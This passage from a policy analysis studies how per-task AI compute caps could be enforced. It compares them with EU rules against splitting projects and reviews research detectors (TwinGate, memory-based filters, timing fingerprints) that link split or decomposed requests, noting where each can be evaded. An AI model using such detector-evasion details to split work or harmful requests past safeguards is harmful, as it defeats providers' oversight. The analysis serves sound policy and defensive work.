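Under a cap of 1 million tokens, the 130-call job would stop after its first call. Starting more subagents wouldn't get around the cap, because they would all share the same budget. FactGate requires a human to approve each delegated agent, which would be impractical for a project like Carlini's, which had nearly 2,000 sessions. A compute ledger could let the orchestrator add subagents without approval, since adding them wouldn't increase the budget.

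Registering a second task brings extra budget. Wu acknowledges that splitting one objective between separately approved tasks creates "fresh capacity no ledger spans", and relies on the approver to notice. That may work inside a company, where the approver knows the staff and the data. A public office that issued task numbers for millions of AI jobs a day couldn't read them all, so an orchestrator could register 130 jobs for one goal. A company can also route every query to its own database through one gateway, whereas an AI user could run part of the work on an open model at home, without a task number.

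### Planting a forest 70 hectares at a time

European environmental law has a rule against splitting projects that applies however developers describe them. A 1985 directive requires an assessment before authorities approve any project likely to have significant environmental effects. Each country can set thresholds for many kinds of project. Ireland required an assessment for new forests only above 70 hectares, counting any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years. This threshold aggregated plantings by applicant, place and time, but several developers could still plant a whole protected area if each stayed within 70 hectares.

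In *Commission v Ireland*, a case brought by the European Commission, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) found that Ireland had exceeded its discretion because it had set thresholds without making sure that people couldn't defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects. One example came from the Burren, an area of rare limestone pavement, where a survey had found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares in total. The sites averaged about 4 hectares each, while the threshold for clearing land was 100 hectares, and nobody had carried out an assessment.

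Ireland objected that the Commission hadn't proved any actual abuse of the thresholds. The Court said the Commission didn't have to, because the fault lay in the wording of the rule. By the same reasoning, a compute cap that applied only to single calls would be defective even if no one had evaded it.

The Court repeated the principle in later rulings. The most recent one in the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a collection of the Court's decisions, is from 2022. In a 2015 case about exploratory drilling in Austria, the Court said that authorities must consider a project together with other projects, even those of a different kind, and must look beyond municipal boundaries. An Austrian court later overturned a permit for the drilling because two ministries hadn't investigated the combined effects. The authorities then investigated them and decided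 that no assessment was necessary.

The environmental rule can count the work of unconnected developers together because their effects combine in the same bog or valley. The organisations Osogami describes, which unknowingly run the same agent on the same problem, share no such place. For AI calls, the closest equivalent is a final output that uses all of them.

The directive also requires only an assessment and doesn't forbid harmful projects. If the authorities group too many projects together, the developer has to pay for a study but may still be able to build. A compute cap could similarly use a broad rule for grouping work if exceeding the cap only triggered a report. If exceeding it stopped the job, grouping unrelated work would do much more harm.

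Even in environmental law, it isn't always clear what a project is. The Commission also wanted Ireland to assess the growth of sheep farming, which had damaged large areas of land. Ireland replied that farmers would then need permission every time they wanted more sheep. The Court decided that the Commission hadn't shown that this kind of farming was a "project".

### Broad goals and narrow goals

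AI use raises the same problem constantly. One could describe Carlini's work as a single task of more than 2 billion tokens ("write a C compiler") or as nearly 2,000 tasks of about a million tokens each ("make the next failing test pass"). Both descriptions are true, and the agents did choose their tasks one at a time. Under a per-task cap, users would truthfully give the narrower description.

To decide whether the parts of a job count as one task, a regulator could ask whether the user would have wanted one part without the rest. In a survey of 130 companies, the report on each company may be useful by itself, so the survey could count as 130 tasks. The middle step of a proof is usually worth little without the other steps, so the proof would be one task. The test is less clear for a bug repaired while building a compiler, because the repair is useful by itself and is also a step towards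 the finished compiler.

The causal graph doesn't depend on how users describe their goals, but it does depend on what counts as an output. If the 130 company reports stay in separate files, each is a separate output under the cap. If a model then reads them and writes a ranking, the ranking is a single output with 130 million tokens behind it, which is over the cap. The same survey would be legal if the user read the reports and wrote the ranking by hand, because no output would be over the cap.

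The law could instead put the burden on customers by treating everything a customer runs in 30 days as one task unless they register separate ones, and by making false registration an offence. Customers whose total stayed under the cap would not need to register anything. However, a software company might have to register thousands of tasks a day, and 130 people could still split the work by running one call each. The descriptions customers registered would also be weak evidence by themselves, so a regulator who doubted them would have to infer the real goal from the traffic.

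## Detecting that separate calls belong together

If nobody declares that 130 calls serve one goal, a provider has to infer it from its own records, using the calls' content and the way the customer's software sends them. No experiment so far has involved a task split to stay under a compute cap. The closest ones concern harmful requests divided into harmless-looking parts, and copying campaigns that used many accounts.

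### Judging calls alone or with a memory

Most safety filters check each call separately. They can catch a forbidden question, but they let through a call that looks like ordinary work, regardless of the calls before it. A filter that stores earlier calls compares each new call with them.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much remembering earlier calls helps a detector. They had a model write thousands of questions about biology and computer security, and kept the roughly 1% that well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. A weak model then split these questions, along with others that well-guarded models normally answer, into harmless-looking parts. The detector had to tell which parts came from the refused questions.

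The evaluation used AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, scored 0.60 on single parts, and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the examples.

The test with memory simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts each. The system kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and a model read them together before judging the user. This raised Llama Guard's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86. The method needed only one short list per user and one extra model call per prompt.

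Even with a memory, most of the detector's alarms were false. When 1 prompt in 100 was harmful and the detector was set to catch 90% of harmful cases, 87% of its alarms were false, compared with 98.5% without a memory.

A detector that relies on a person's past calls works only if the provider can trace those calls to one account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that such detectors are limited when requests can't be tied to an identity, and that stronger identity checks take away some of users' access and privacy.

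### Finding related requests in anonymous traffic

TwinGate, a system released in April 2026, treats all the requests reaching a provider as one anonymous stream and looks for requests that are parts of the same harmful goal. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 3.62 million requests to train and test the system. It includes about 604,000 unrelated ordinary requests, 250,000 ordinary tasks divided into parts, and 8,681 harmful goals also divided into parts. They kept a tenth of the goals for the final test.

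For each new request, TwinGate does the following:

1. Two small neural networks each turn the request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One network is a standard one. Sun and colleagues trained the other to give similar vectors to parts of the same harmful goal, even when their wording has nothing in common.
2. If the standard vector nearly matches that of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. This keeps common harmless questions from setting off alarms.
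3. Otherwise it searches for the most similar earlier request by the trained vector. If the similarity is above a threshold, it blocks the new request.
4. It stores both vectors and the decision for later comparisons.

TwinGate caught more than 76% of the harmful goals while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A goal counted as caught if the system blocked at least one of its parts. In one test, the first block came at part 2.65 on average, so the user had usually received one or two answers already. A monitor that read a window of recent requests caught a similar share of goals but wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless requests.

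The system ran on one server with four Nvidia A100 chips and handled over 1,700 requests a second, with 99% of checks taking less than 300 milliseconds. Filters built on larger models managed about 200 a second on the same server. But at 1,700 requests a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would wrongly block about 290,000 requests a day. Long projects would be affected most. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary project of 130 calls would have a 23% chance of at least one.

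In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) looked for groups of accounts instead of related requests. The method summarises the topics each account asks about, compares them with the previous month's traffic, and flags accounts that differ from that traffic in the same way. Khilar developed it on about a million real chat messages and tested it on 17 later weeks, adding a simulated campaign of 50 accounts trying to copy a model. It caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Detectors that judged each account separately caught almost none in the development weeks.

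The detector catches a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week, such as students with the same homework. Groups of accounts running a standard set of test questions, as a customer might to evaluate a model, set off one version of the detector in about 80% of weeks. When that version caught a campaign, nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it found only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. That is enough to start an investigation, but adding up the flagged accounts' compute would give far too low a total for the campaign.

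The simulated campaigns also made up at least 14% of the accounts examined. Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less. If someone split a task over 26 accounts at a provider with a million customers, the share would be 0.0026%.

### Recognising a common sender from timing

The dispatcher, the part of the customer's software that decides which account sends the next request, can leave a pattern of its own. Khilar's November 2026 study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, looked for this pattern using only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished.

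Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before it sends its next request. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but there are never more than eight requests running, and the total stays steady. Forty unrelated people would produce a total that varies much more. The study measures this with the ratio

R = (variance of the total) / (sum of the variances of the individual accounts).

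For unrelated accounts, R is about 1. If each program is busy a fraction p of the time and picks among M accounts at random, then R = (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). With p = 0.8 and M = 40, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2. Other dispatchers leave other patterns. For example, if a dispatcher uses its accounts in a fixed order, accounts next to each other on its list tend to be busy at overlapping times.

Timing analysis works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts in a group, perhaps from a shared payment card. In a live test with 742 simulated accounts, it started with 20% of a group and ranked the remaining accounts. Within 20 minutes, it reached an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for four common kinds of dispatcher. Khilar then added simulated groups to three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public AI service, with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts an hour. The AUC for the same four kinds was 0.94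 to 1.00.

A ranking with a high AUC can still put many innocent accounts near the top. In an earlier run, the AUC for one group was 0.97, but 28% of the accounts at the top of its ranking were innocent. The AUC for some other dispatchers was only 0.64 to 0.81, and for a group of simulated AI agents, the ranking was no better than chance. The result for agents matters for a compute cap because agents do most of the long jobs.

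Without any known accounts to start from, the method did much worse. When it searched all the accounts on Chutes, it missed the planted group in every hour. It found a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to one model. A later search of only the busier accounts found another group of 56. Both looked like the work of software distributing requests among the accounts in turn, which may have been legitimate. When the method examined random groups of real accounts, it flagged at most 4% of them.

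An honest company that spread its work over ten accounts looked the same as a copying campaign, and timing analysis identified its remaining accounts perfectly. This could help enforce a cap on each customer's total, because the company's accounts should count together anyway. It helps little with a cap on each task, since one sender may be running a thousand unrelated jobs. A split task may also have too few calls to leave a pattern. The example task has 130 calls in total, and the tests on Chutes included only accounts with at least ten requests in the hour.

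### A hundred innocent projects for each real one

Honest users would far outnumber evaders among the accounts flagged for making many small calls, and much better detectors have the same problem. Suppose a provider handles a million projects a month, and 1 in 10,000 is a task split to get under the cap. That makes 100 split tasks and 999,900 ordinary projects. If the detector catches every split task and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary projects, the number of innocent projects flagged for each real one is

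(0.01 × 999,900) / 100 ≈ 100.

If the detector caught only 76% of the split tasks, it would flag about 132 innocent projects for each split task it caught. At ten minutes per project, checking all the flags would take around 1,700 hours a month. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for the detector to flag only one innocent project per split task caught.

The published rates can't go directly into this formula because none of them is per project. TwinGate's 0.2% is per request, the 2% for topic monitoring is per week, and the timing figures are for groups of accounts. A detector with a low rate per request could still flag a large share of long projects, as the 130-call example shows.

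A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two independent tests that each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary projects would both flag only 0.01% of them. But tests of content and timing probably aren't independent. A company running agents through several accounts sends related prompts from shared software, so both tests could easily flag it.

The second test could also be a closer reading by a language model. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups similar transcripts from different accounts and passes only the rare suspicious group to a language model, which reads the transcripts together. It caught cyberattacks that had been split up earlier and more often than a comparable standard monitor did, and it added almost no delay to most traffic. To enforce a compute cap, the model would have to decide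 whether the transcripts belong to the same job, which is harder when none of them contains anything wrong.

### When the split task looks ordinary

People who build detectors for harmful requests know roughly what to look for, but a job that exceeds a compute cap could be a compiler, a proof or a survey of 130 companies. Brown and colleagues' system stores the prompts that look most harmful, and it would have no basis for choosing which parts of a compiler to store.

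TwinGate's training also makes it poorly suited to this use. Sun and colleagues trained it to group the parts of harmful goals together and used ordinary requests only as examples to keep apart from them, so it never learned to connect the parts of an ordinary task. Their dataset includes 250,000 ordinary tasks split into parts, which could be used to train a detector that does. They also trained a version that grouped ordinary requests, but they tested only how well it found harmful ones, and it did far worse.

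To show that a task went over the cap, a provider has to link enough calls to exceed it, whereas blocking one part may be enough to spoil a harmful plan. In the 130-call job, two calls would be enough, because each uses the full 1 million tokens. MAKER's answers averaged 538 tokens, so the provider would need to link about 1,860 of them. Those would be easy to match because every prompt repeats the same rules, but the parts of a software project have much less in common.

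Mistaken links do more damage under a compute cap than in a filter for harmful requests. If a filter groups ten students who ask about the same homework, it finds nothing harmful and can leave them alone. Under a cap of 1 million tokens per task, ten students who used 200,000 tokens each would appear to be one task of 2 million. Treating related calls as suspicious in themselves would not help, because ordinary AI agents produce them all day.

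A job that runs as a chain may be easier to recognise, because text from one answer turns up in a later prompt, as it does with Delethink. A provider could store short codes computed from its answers and check new prompts against them. A match is probably better evidence than a shared topic, but none of these experiments tested this. The method would also produce false matches, because people often paste an AI's answer into a new conversation or copy one that someone else has published.

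### Keeping the history

To find a few split tasks, a provider has to keep records of everyone's calls. In the invented example, it would keep the history of 9,999 ordinary projects for each split one. Ansari doubts whether privacy law allows monitoring individual queries, and those doubts are stronger for a system that stores the queries to compare them.

How much data a detector must store depends on its design. Brown and colleagues' detector stores at most 30 prompts per user, but these are the ones that look worst out of context. TwinGate can work from vectors and past decisions without storing the prompts. A vector still records roughly what a person asked about, and Sun and colleagues say that storing vectors indefinitely would violate privacy principles and fill the available memory.

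They therefore tested a version that merges similar old entries when space runs out. It worked nearly as well with room for a quarter of the requests as with unlimited memory, but clearly worse with room for 15%. Merging doesn't guarantee deletion, because each new match renews an entry. A trace of an old request could remain as long as people keep making similar ones.

Storing requests over a long time window would be expensive. One A100 chip with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about 6 million requests, which arrive in under an hour at 1,700 a second. At that rate, 4.4 billion requests would arrive in thirty days. Storing the two sets of vectors for only a quarter of them would still fill about 370 chips. Slower storage would be cheaper. Nobody has tested whether merging works as well over a month of real traffic.

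Khilar's topic monitor uses a longer history, about twelve weeks, because it compares each week with the eight weeks before it, and each of those with the month before it. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days, although a provider could keep weekly statistics instead of prompts. If OpenAI doesn't retain a customer's content at all, no detector could later compare the content of that customer's calls.

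Linking calls by their timing requires the least data. The provider stores two timestamps and an account for each request, and 20 minutes of data was enough to extend a known group. These records show when someone works and how heavily they use AI, but little about what they are working on. Providers could also share them more easily than prompts, which may contain a customer's trade secrets.

A rule on how long providers may keep call histories would therefore also limit the cap's time window. If providers had to delete prompts and vectors after 30 days, a cap that relied on matching content couldn't have a window longer than that.
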